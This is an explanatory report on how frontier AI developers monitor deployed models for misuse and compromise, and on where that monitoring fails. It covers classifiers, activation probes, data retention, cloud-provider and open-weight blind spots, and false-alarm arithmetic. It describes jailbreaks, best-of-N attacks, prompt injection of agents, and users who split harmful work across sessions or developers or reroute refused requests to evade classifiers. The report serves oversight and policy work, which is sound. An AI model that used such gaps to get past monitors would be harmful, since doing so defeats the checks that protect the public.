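# Can AI developers detect misuse and compromise of their deployed models?

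## What would it mean for a developer to detect misuse or compromise?

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They let the public and other businesses use these models under policies that forbid purposes such as fraud, breaking into computers and weapons work. Misuse means using a model for a forbidden purpose. Compromise means unauthorised access to an account, to a company's systems or to the model itself.

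Developers look for both misuse and compromise using monitors, which are automated checks on the traffic between users and models, and human investigators. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a team that takes leads from detection tools, the company's enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources. So Anthropic learns about some activity on its own systems from outsiders. How much it could learn from its own records depends partly on how the user reached the model.

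### How people reach a model

Most people use a chat product, such as the ChatGPT or Claude app. They sign in, and the company stores their conversations so they can reopen them later. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and its classifiers' scores for up to seven years. Classifiers are models that sort text into categories such as "probable fraud".

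Software reaches a model through an API (application programming interface) and identifies itself with an API key, a secret string tied to a paying customer's account. By default, OpenAI logs API use for up to 30 days to watch for abuse, and the logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a similar 30-day limit for ordinary API traffic. OpenAI lets approved customers keep their content out of its logs, for example through zero data retention, a contract term under which the developer does not store a customer's inputs and outputs. An API customer is often another business with its own users, and the developer may know those users only as text arriving under that business's key.

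Coding agents are programs, such as Claude Code, that read files, write code and run commands on the user's computer. Anthropic receives only what the agent sends back to the model. How much of that data the developer keeps depends on the account the agent uses. Sessions on a consumer plan fall under the consumer rules, while zero data retention can apply when a company uses its own API key, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

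Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Claude through their cloud services, and here the record may sit with somebody else. On Amazon Bedrock, and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud provider processes the data. In Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic does. For its most capable models Anthropic's documentation requires 30 days of retention wherever customers use them, but on Amazon's and Google's platforms the retained data stay with the cloud provider. (Sources conflict on whether this rule still holds. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported its end, yet Anthropic's documentation, which already covers the later Fable 5.2, still states it.)

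Finally, some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own hardware. Their requests never pass through the developer's systems, so the developer has no traffic to monitor.

### Four kinds of event

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to prevent. Researchers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares them to a recipe that a user can follow repeatedly to get accurate harmful information, rather than a single toxic remark. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, to help with cyberattacks. When the research organisation FAR.AI tested the same model for *Introducing the AI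 Security Leaderboard* (2026), the model withstood every attack the testers ran, and they found no universal jailbreak below an estimated cost of $14,000. The two results are compatible because one team can find an attack that another missed.

Plenty of misuse needs no jailbreak. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation that the company traced to a French advertising agency. The operators had Claude write and rewrite news stories for about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Their prompts specified a data format, character limits and three or four internal links per article. A legitimate publisher might send much the same request. Investigators tied the sites to a single account partly because the operators had registered the domains within ten weeks and hosted them on shared infrastructure, which nobody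 could have learned from one prompt.

Stolen accounts and keys are a form of compromise. Anthropic describes criminals, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who took AI keys from companies they had broken into and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The keys came from customers' systems, and Anthropic's own were not breached. The case involved both compromise and misuse, and a developer could notice one without the other. A thief using a stolen key is also hard to identify, because the developer's records show the activity under the name of the customer who owns the key. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* (2026) describes how malware on a user's computer can give similar access to a chat account by copying a session that is already logged in.

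Stolen weights are the fourth kind. Suppose an intruder gets an engineer's login and copies the files that hold a model's weights to an outside server. Security specialists call this exfiltration, which means moving data out of a system without permission. The intruder can then run the model privately, like someone who downloaded published weights, and the developer can't monitor that use. A real group that Anthropic tracks as GTG-50020 wanted only access to a Claude model before its release. It attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways in, all of which failed. Even if it had succeeded, the model would have stayed on Anthropic's systems, where its use could still leave records.

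### From a signal to a report

When a company says it "detected" misuse or compromise, it could mean several different things. A hypothetical case makes them easier to distinguish.

A small bookkeeping firm accidentally publishes its API key in some code. On a Monday, a thief finds the key and uses it to write phishing emails in a bank's name. The developer's monitor scores several hundred of the requests as probable fraud and logs the scores. Nobody reads them, because fraud ranks low in the review queue that week and the firm has been a customer for two years without incident. The key still works six weeks later, when the bank's security staff trace the emails and call the developer. An engineer then searches the log and finds the scores from that first Monday.

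The developer could truthfully say that its systems had flagged the thief on day one, because they had recorded a signal. But no person or other software recognised what the signal meant, so nobody cut off the key or told the bookkeeping firm, the bank or the police. Recording a signal, recognising what it means, acting on it and telling others can each fail separately. A better monitor would not have helped this developer, because the failure came after the monitor had worked.

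In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company had handled the suspect's ChatGPT account in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer the matter to law enforcement. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral at the time.

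So OpenAI recorded a signal, recognised a violation and acted on it, but took no further steps. O'Leary added that the company would refer the same account to police under its revised criteria. That is an admission about the threshold for telling outsiders, and has little to do with the monitor. In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

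The letter also describes an earlier kind of failure, in which OpenAI did not know whose account it had. The suspect had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system meant to catch banned users who come back, but the company found this account only after the suspect's name became public.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, draws a related distinction between reporting incidents to an authority and responding to them, which means containing and repairing the damage. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that a duty to report does not by itself give anyone the capacity to respond. In the Forum's scheme, response starts once somebody has identified an incident, so it does not cover the stage at which things went wrong in the bookkeeping story.

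### Blocking an attempt and knowing about it

A model can refuse a request without anyone at the company knowing. Anthropic's 2026 report on misuse describes an operator in the Central African Republic who used Claude to produce pro-Russian material for a radio station. The operator asked Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to anonymous sources and carried on. Anthropic says it first identified the network through a tip from outside investigators, the All Eyes on Wagner project, but doesn't say whether the refusal came before or after the tip. If the refusal came first, Claude turned down the operation's most aggressive request before anyone at Anthropic knew the operation existed.

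This also matters when interpreting jailbreak tests. FAR.AI's $14,000 is an estimate of what an attacker would have to spend to get past a model's safeguards. It doesn't cover whether the developer's staff would notice the attempts, which may matter more when the attacker is patient and can keep trying after many failures.

A developer can also learn of misuse without blocking it, and may learn only part of what happened. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some serious risks show up only across several interactions, while OpenAI's existing checks for customers on zero data retention judge each interaction individually. A newer system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related interactions. When it finds one, OpenAI's staff learn the category and severity of the alert but do not see the text unless the customer chooses to share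 it. They may therefore know what type of thing happened but be unable to establish the specifics.

### Four measures

Suppose a developer handles a million conversations in a day, and 100 of them are harmful. The base rate is the share of all conversations that are harmful, here 1 in 10,000. The miss rate is the share of harmful conversations that the monitor fails to flag, so a monitor that misses 10 of the 100 has a miss rate of 10%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations that the monitor flags. Even a 1% false alarm rate would leave reviewers with about 10,000 harmless conversations mixed in with the 90 harmful ones.

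Detection lag, which security firms call dwell time, is the time from the start of misuse or an intrusion to its discovery. It depends heavily on what counts as discovery. In the bookkeeping case, the lag was less than a day if the monitor's score counts, and six weeks if somebody had to understand it.

### Why the answer matters

Developers' safety policies rely on safeguards, including monitoring, to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that monitoring mostly supports detection and escalation. It reduces risk only if its signals reliably lead to a timely response, such as human review or restricted access. The paper also finds very little evidence on how well AI safeguards perform over long periods of real use. Developers gather that evidence partly by catching people who get past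 their safeguards, so their figures leave out anyone they fail to notice.

Incident-reporting laws also depend on detection. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", and the EU's AI Act has a comparable duty for "serious incidents". A specific event triggers such a report, so a company that has not noticed the event has nothing to file. From the lack of a report alone, a regulator cannot tell whether the company missed an incident or had none.

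Public statements about risk need similar care. In its report on misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. It credits safeguards that greatly reduce the models' ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks, and it may well be right. But Anthropic released the first generally available Fable model only on June 9, 2026, so the period includes less than three months of public use. Attackers may have stayed away or failed, or they may have succeeded without anyone noticing. To tell which happened, readers would need to know how often Anthropic's monitors miss this kind of activity and how long its investigators usually take to find it.

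## How do developers monitor for misuse, and how accurate are the monitors?

Large developers handle far more traffic than people could read, so they monitor it in layers. Automated checks that need little compute run on everything, checks that need more compute run on whatever the first ones flag, and people look at what remains. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an OpenAI system that starts with probes on a model's internal activity, continues with a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and ends with a human response. OpenAI uses it to catch misbehaviour by its own AI agents rather than misuse by customers, but the misuse monitors that Anthropic and Google have described start in a similar way.

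### Classifiers that read the text

An input classifier scores a user's prompt before the model answers it and can block the request. An output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind, which used one of each. The researchers wrote a document defining harmful and permissible content, then generated artificial training examples from it. To cover a new danger, they could change the document and generate more examples.

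That system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Its output classifier also judged each answer without seeing the question, and some dangerous answers look harmless on their own. Anthropic's researchers therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. Testers asked to break both systems found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries to the new classifier and 13 in 695,000 queries to the old system. The new classifier's rate was about half the old system's, although 2 is too few for a precise comparison.

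The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run, so the team put a smaller classifier in front of a large one. The small classifier screens every exchange and passes about 10% to the large one. Because its flags only trigger this second check, it can raise many false alarms without customers noticing. Together with newer models and some engineering, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost because it ran on every exchange.

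All these figures concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few customers have an innocent reason to want detailed help with making a nerve agent, so harmful requests are fairly easy to tell from legitimate ones. This is much harder for hacking, where a company testing its own defences may ask for the same things as a criminal.

### Probes that read the model's internal activity

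When a language model processes text, it computes thousands of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). These numbers are called activations, and they carry information about what the text means. A probe is a small classifier trained on them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

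p = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ the function that maps the total into that range. The model already computes x to answer, so the probe adds very little computation. It also gives a new score at every token, so the developer can interrupt an answer mid-sentence. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model.

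Anthropic's newest published design screens all traffic with a linear probe, then uses a probe and a text classifier together to judge whatever the first probe flags. In a "shadow deployment", where researchers ran the design on real traffic without acting on the results, it flagged 0.05% of that traffic. It uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, testers found no universal jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions.

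Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that the earlier two-stage system had also survived its official testing programme, but that expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. A failure to find one in 1,700 hours shows that the attack takes a lot of work for people like the testers who spent those hours, but it is much weaker evidence about a better-equipped attacker.

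Google uses probes against cyber misuse in its public Gemini products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds. The system lets a prompt through if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and has a language model judge it if the score falls in between. In the paper's tests, sending the language model fewer than 10% of prompts produced a lower miss rate than having it judge all of them. One such cascade had a lower overall error than the language model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though with wide error bars.

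Long inputs caused trouble for probes that average their scores over the whole prompt. If 50 tokens in a 50,000-token prompt are incriminating, they get only a thousandth of the total weight, and the signal disappears. Kramár and colleagues got better results by using the highest-scoring token or short window instead of the average. Their changes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

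### A probe compared with language models

The most detailed recent test comes from Reflection AI, which develops the model Beam. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe trained on more than a million labelled "chunks" of agent sessions, each a single request, action or explanation. Unlike a plain linear probe, this probe keeps a running memory of earlier tokens, so its score for a command can depend on what the user asked for twenty messages before.

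They tested it on 6,282 sessions containing 25,004 harmful and 91,585 harmless chunks. For comparison, they gave the same chunks to general-purpose language models, including Kimi K3, along with the preceding conversation and a written policy. They set each monitor's threshold on separate data so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions, then repeated the test with a limit of 1%.

| Share caught | Probe | Kimi K3 |
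| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful chunks, 5% limit | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmful chunks, 1% limit | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Sessions containing harm, 5% limit | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Sessions containing harm, 1% limit | 80.2% | 64.9% |

The paper's headline result, in the first row, measures how well each monitor finds the particular stretches where harm occurs, which matters if the developer wants to stop an agent while it is causing harm. For picking out sessions to review later, the two monitors perform almost equally well at the 5% limit. The probe is still clearly better at the 1% limit, which is closer to what a service with millions of customers could tolerate.

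Even a good probe often raises an alert late. Of the 2,828 sessions that contained harm, the probe first raised an alert before the first harmful chunk in 279, during it in 1,586, and after it in 795 (about 28%). It never raised an alert in the other 168. Some of the late alerts may still have come before the agent did anything harmful, because the first harmful chunk could be the user's request.

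Running the probe takes a little computing power. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing the model's four GPUs (the chips that run it), output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own GPU reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but the developer has to pay for that fifth GPU.

Results may well be worse in practice. A language model labelled the chunks, and the researchers left a chunk unlabelled and unscored if the model's judgements conflicted. The test therefore omits many of the cases where harmful and legitimate work are hardest to tell apart. At the 1% limit, the probe also caught only 72.7% of harmful sessions from deployment data, compared with 92.1% of those from the researchers' own synthetic campaign.

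An older study, *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), found instead that general-purpose models beat specialised monitors. On a benchmark called BELLS, asking a general-purpose model whether a question was harmful worked much better than using commercial filters, some of which recognised familiar jailbreaks but missed harmful questions asked directly. The results don't really conflict, because the two studies tested very different kinds of specialised monitor. Reflection AI's probe uses the activations of a large model and had far more relevant training data than the filters.

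### Language models that review whole sessions

A language model can also read a session from the beginning and judge where it is heading. This is the natural way to catch a user who reaches a harmful goal through requests that each look innocent. But it takes a lot of computation, because the model may have to reread the conversation after each new step. If it gives a verdict after each of an agent's 30 messages, and the developer averages five verdicts each time to reduce noise, one session needs 150 calls to the reviewing model.

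*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 recorded sessions. In some sessions, the user split a harmful goal into innocuous requests. Others contained a prompt injection, an instruction that a third party plants in something the agent reads, such as an email. The benchmark also includes harmless sessions and sessions in which the agent refuses.

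The researchers measured how well each monitor separated harmful sessions from harmless ones using AUC, the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. One monitor read the full conversation and judged the intent behind the tasks. It scored 0.96 on harm spread over requests but only 0.52 on prompt injections, where the user's requests are innocent and only the agent's behaviour shows that something is wrong. A monitor that read the same conversation but was told to judge the agent's current action scored 0.95 on harm spread over requests and 0.985 on prompt injections.

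The researchers then tested whether the alert came at the right time. In one example, an agent decides to send a phishing email at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alert counts as timely if it first appears between those two messages. With a false alarm rate of at most 10%, the monitor that judged actions flagged 94% of the sessions with spread-out harm, but its first flag was timely in only 43%. With the best set-up, the first flag was timely in about 50%.

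Most of the badly timed flags were early, often on preparatory steps. If a developer automatically stops flagged agents, early flags interrupt people who may not have done anything wrong yet. They are hardly a problem if the developer only wants a list of sessions to investigate. The strict timing score is therefore much better suited to evaluating monitors for automatic stopping than for choosing sessions to investigate.

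Most of the monitors that judged actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the sessions in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms, since the agent did nothing harmful. But an investigator may well want to know who made the request. After Claude refused the radio station propagandist, for example, the propagandist carried on with a milder version.

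One model, Gemma 4, wrote all the agents' replies and simulated every tool they used. The researchers note that good performance on the benchmark is not evidence that a monitor would catch an attacker who is trying to evade it.

### Account signals and human investigators

Developers can also look for misuse in account records instead of text. Useful signals include how the customer pays, where they connect from, how many requests they send and when, and whether the account shares details with one the developer has banned. These checks need little computing power because they use records that companies already keep for billing and security.

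Suppose the bookkeeping firm from the previous section has a key that produces a few dozen requests a day, during office hours, for two years. Then several hundred requests arrive overnight from another country. This change is worth checking even if none of the emails in those requests looks suspicious. But the firm might have hired a contractor abroad or launched a new product, so the signal is better for choosing accounts to examine than for proving misuse. None of the benchmarks above measures how accurate such signals are, because that would require accounts with realistic histories, and the benchmarks consist of separate sessions.

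Human investigators can use evidence from outside the developer's systems, as Anthropic's did when they linked fake news sites through domain registrations. They can also ask a customer what a job was for, compare notes with another company or recognise a known criminal group's habits. But they are slow, and they can begin only after something has drawn attention to an account, whereas an input classifier acts before the model starts to answer. Every false alarm from the earlier layers also takes some of the investigators' time, and there can be a very large number of them.

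### Why most flags are false alarms

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a jailbreak detector with a miss rate of 0.3% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Even with error rates this low, most flags can be false when misuse is rare. Suppose a developer runs a monitor with the same rates on 10 million sessions, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. The monitor would catch nearly all of the 100 harmful sessions, but it would also flag about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. Only about 1 in 100 of the roughly 10,100 flags would be correct.

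In general, if b is the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is:

b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

When harmful use is very rare, the share of flagged cases that are harmful depends mostly on how the rate of harmful use (b) compares with the false alarm rate (f). Reducing the false alarm rate tenfold would remove about 9,000 harmless cases from those flagged, while reducing the miss rate from 0.3% to zero would add less than one harmful case.

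Piet and colleagues used data with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries, so about one query in six was a jailbreak. On that mixture, the same rates would give about 3,888 real flags and 20 false ones. More than 99% of flags would be real, compared with 1% in the example above, even though the monitor is the same. A developer therefore can't work out from a benchmark result how many of its own flags will be real.

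Reviewing the 10,100 flags at ten minutes each would take one person about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. Suppose a language model reviews them first, misses 5% of the harmful sessions and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. That would leave about 95 real cases and 100 false alarms. Nearly half the remaining flags would be real, and one person could check them all in under a week.

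That is probably too optimistic. The harmless sessions that reach the second stage are those the first stage mistakenly flagged, such as a security consultant testing a client's network, and the second stage may well make the same mistake. If the reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of them, about 1,000 false alarms remain beside the 95 real cases, and roughly 1 flag in 12 is real. A second stage also can't recover anything the first stage missed, which is a good reason to let the first stage flag generously, as Anthropic does when it passes on 10% of traffic.

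Published rates for real monitors give similar numbers. If Anthropic's final system flagged 0.05% of the 10 million sessions, it would produce 5,000 flags. Even if these included all 100 harmful sessions, 98% of the flags would be false. The older system, at 0.38%, would produce 38,000 flags.

For Alfano and colleagues' probe, the share of flags that are real depends heavily on the kind of harmless traffic. At the 1% limit, the probe flagged 0.09% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from a separate collection. On 10 million sessions, that rate would produce 9,000 false alarms. If the probe also caught 73 of the 100 harmful sessions, as its result on deployment data suggests, about 1 flag in 125 would be real. But in the researchers' main test, it flagged 1.32% of the harmless deployment sessions, which would mean 132,000 false alarms and about 1 real flag in 1,800. The researchers describe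 the harmless sessions they used to set the thresholds as challenging, so the rate on ordinary traffic might be closer to 0.09%.

Pramod and colleagues' benchmark limits the false-positive rate to 10%, which would allow a million false alarms in ten million harmless sessions. That limit is useful for comparing monitors, but no company could have people review that many sessions.

A developer also can't work out the base rate by counting flags. In the example, a false alarm rate of 0.101% instead of 0.1% would add 100 flags, as many as there are harmful sessions. Nobody knows a monitor's false alarm rate on live traffic that precisely. Someone has to examine the flagged sessions to learn how many are harmful, and unflagged sessions to learn how many harmful ones the monitor missed. With 1 harmful session in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged sessions would most likely contain no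 misuse even if the monitor missed every harmful session.

### Why laboratory accuracy may not last

Attacks change over time, so a detector that isn't retrained can miss more of them. Piet and colleagues collected jailbreaks that people shared online between February and December 2023, then trained a detector on only the first month. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Retraining the detector every week cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The retraining needed no new human labels because the detector learned from its own labels for the new prompts.

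This retraining works when new jailbreaks are similar enough to old ones for the previous week's detector to recognise them. It can fail when an attack is completely different, because the detector will label it harmless and then be trained on that wrong label. To catch such attacks, the researchers built a separate tool that tests whether a suspicious prompt makes a model answer questions already known to be harmful. The tool missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 1%, which was more than the retrained detector missed, but it found some that the retrained detector had not.

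The study's data are old, and the researchers assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to get around it. Reflection AI's jailbreak test has a similar limit, because it checked which attacks already launched at Beam the probe would have flagged. With the probe, the share of attempts that succeeded without a flag fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. For 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, at least one successful attack still went unflagged. The attacker got no feedback from the probe, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the attacker could keep adjusting until the alerts stopped.

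Monitors can also mistake legitimate security work for misuse. Alfano and colleagues tested their probe on 1,000 harmful requests about attack techniques and 750 harmless cybersecurity requests. At the 5% limit, it caught 78.7% of the harmful requests and flagged 5.73% of the harmless ones, compared with only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. People who defend computer systems for a living are therefore especially likely to be flagged by mistake. Loosening the monitor to spare them will let more attackers through, unless the developer can tell the groups apart another way, such as by checking who the customer is.

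Finally, harm can be spread over many requests that look innocent individually. The monitors in the Oxford benchmark could usually detect that something was wrong because each harmful goal unfolded within one recorded conversation. Real users can pursue a goal over several conversations, days apart. A monitor that judges each conversation separately can then miss the goal, however accurate it is, because no single conversation shows it. To connect the conversations, the developer needs to have kept the earlier ones, know that they are related and have a reason to look.

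## Which uses of a model can its developer not see?

The customer's contract, the company serving the model and the age of a conversation determine whether the developer still has that conversation to compare with a new one. This leaves some uses partly hidden from the developer and a few completely hidden.

### How long developers keep text

Retention terms differ between developers, and Google has different terms for its Gemini API and for Google Cloud. The table combines the current terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with Google's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers the Gemini API.

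| Service and date of terms | Unflagged text | Flagged text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic API, November 2026 | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years |
| OpenAI API, November 2026 | Up to 30 days | Longer if needed to prevent harm |
| Gemini API, February 2026 | 55 days | No separate limit given |
| Google Cloud, most Google models, November 2026 | Not logged | Up to 90 days |

Authorised Google employees may read flagged text. But Google Cloud customers who signed a Master Agreement, instead of accepting the online terms, are exempt from this logging by default. Anthropic's 30-day retention period is a maximum, and its developer documentation indicates that it doesn't normally keep conversation content from its less capable models.

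If a developer deletes unflagged text quickly, it can't go back later to look for misuse that its monitor missed. Suppose the bookkeeping firm's developer keeps unflagged text for 30 days and flagged text for two years. When the bank calls after six weeks, investigators can still read every request the monitor flagged, but the unflagged requests from the first 12 days have been deleted, so they can't check whether the monitor missed anything in them.

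Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search could not have found projects that ended before those 30 days.

### Customers with zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the developer must still process the text to answer it, so classifiers and probes can score and block requests as usual. The model has no memory between requests, so each request normally includes the whole conversation so far, and a check on one request can cover a long session. Billing details and request volumes also remain available.

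Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results, and may keep flagged text, even for these customers. It could see that an account had set off the weapons classifier on 40 different days, but it could not read the unflagged requests in between or search earlier traffic for a trick it had just learned about.

OpenAI's staff don't see these customers' text even when a classifier flags it, with an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, and may then keep flagged text and have staff read it. But it must first notify the customer in writing, which also warns a customer who is misusing the model.

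The biggest loss is the ability to compare separate requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through. On its own, each variation may look like an odd request.

For this reason, Anthropic has required 30-day retention for its Fable and Mythos models since June 9, 2026. The rule still applies by default, but eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models without retention, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. This exemption probably explains the conflicting reports about whether the rule had ended. On Amazon's cloud, the exemption runs until December 31, 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

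At least one platform has used a zero-retention service to hide what its users wrote. Anthropic found that the platform gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic began investigating when a classifier blocked one request. It says that this request "would have normally been routed" through the platform, which suggests that the request took a different route and that Anthropic found the platform partly by luck. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero retention.

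### Models served through other companies' clouds

Anthropic doesn't receive customers' text on Amazon Bedrock, except for a brief period after Fable 5 launched in June 2026. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers had to let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. Amazon has since reversed this. Its cloud business, AWS, now keeps all Fable traffic for up to 30 days and reviews it itself, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

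Anthropic therefore cannot see how its models are used on Bedrock, but AWS can still look for misuse of Fable. Bedrock keeps no traffic from Claude Opus 4.8, however. Nearly all the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, so the stricter rule leaves out the kinds of model that people are known to have misused. AWS also sees only its own customers, so if somebody uses Claude through both Anthropic and Bedrock, each company sees only part of that person's use.

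Google Cloud keeps logs of all traffic to Claude Fable and Mythos, and to newer OpenAI models such as GPT Astra, for up to 30 days. Google states that both it and the models' developers run automated tools on these logs. Its terms require customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share data with Anthropic, but according to Anthropic's documentation, the retained data stays in Google's environment. Both could be true if Anthropic's tools run there, but the two pages don't make clear whether they do.

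Anthropic processes Claude's traffic itself on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, but OpenAI could not access the stored prompts for its models there, according to an answer on Microsoft Q&A (2025). Microsoft employees reviewed flagged text unless the customer had permission to opt out. Microsoft acknowledged that detection "may be less accurate" without that review.

### Work divided among several developers

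People can also hide a project by giving each developer only part of it. The biology platform sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, and its builders wrote a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Anthropic could see the requests that Claude had refused before the platform began rerouting them, but the competitor had the answers its own model gave.

Splitting work across sessions with one developer is less effective, because that developer may be able to put the pieces together, but it can still work. An Iranian operator asked Claude for help with malware, and Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the operator broke the work into smaller tasks and spread them over later sessions.

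When the pieces are spread across different companies, no company has a complete record to search. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that no single actor can see all the signs of harm. Anthropic shared its findings on the biology platform with the other AI companies affected, but companies can start sharing only after one of them has noticed something.

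### Open-weight models on private machines

A developer can't see any of the use when someone runs downloaded weights privately. It also can't require the user to run a safety classifier, or cut off access after learning of misuse from the police or the press. A company that rents out the hardware might have some records, but if the model runs on the user's own machine, only the user does.

Anthropic came across a case in which a researcher in China used Claude to build software for electronic warfare and for suppressing air defences. The researcher connected the software to a separate model running on an internal network. Anthropic presumably learned about that model from the researcher's work with Claude. If the researcher had used only the private model, no AI developer would have had anything to investigate.

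### What the text doesn't reveal

Even with a permanent record of every conversation, a developer would often struggle to tell what a user intended. Anthropic's September report describes five biology cases where intent was hard to judge. Anthropic calls the people involved working scientists and does not claim that any of them meant harm.

A request for help with a grant application exposed the biology platform. The applicants wanted to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such research can help people develop vaccines, but it can also make the virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians, yet they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic's classifier had already blocked the requests, but the company investigated further because this kind of research was planned at a military institute.

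Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The results could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, or help somebody create one. Anthropic's classifiers block this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models had mainly provided clerical help with data analysis and study design.

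In the third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. But research into which genes help a virus evade the immune system also helps someone who wants to preserve or strengthen that ability.

The last two cases involved venoms and toxins that could lead to medicines or weapons. One researcher told Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in official progress reports. That looks suspicious, though scientists can have ordinary reasons for secrecy, such as competition. Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases for using Claude from countries it doesn't serve, so it could act without deciding what the research was for. The decision would have been much harder if the researchers had been in a supported country.

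More logs might not have revealed the purpose of the work, because the user may not know it either. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't allow all the beneficial research while stopping the harmful research, and that developers should offer their strongest biology capabilities only to vetted users. Developers can check a user's employer more easily than the user's intentions. But the bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a "credible institutional context", so a developer that checked only credentials might well have given that person access.

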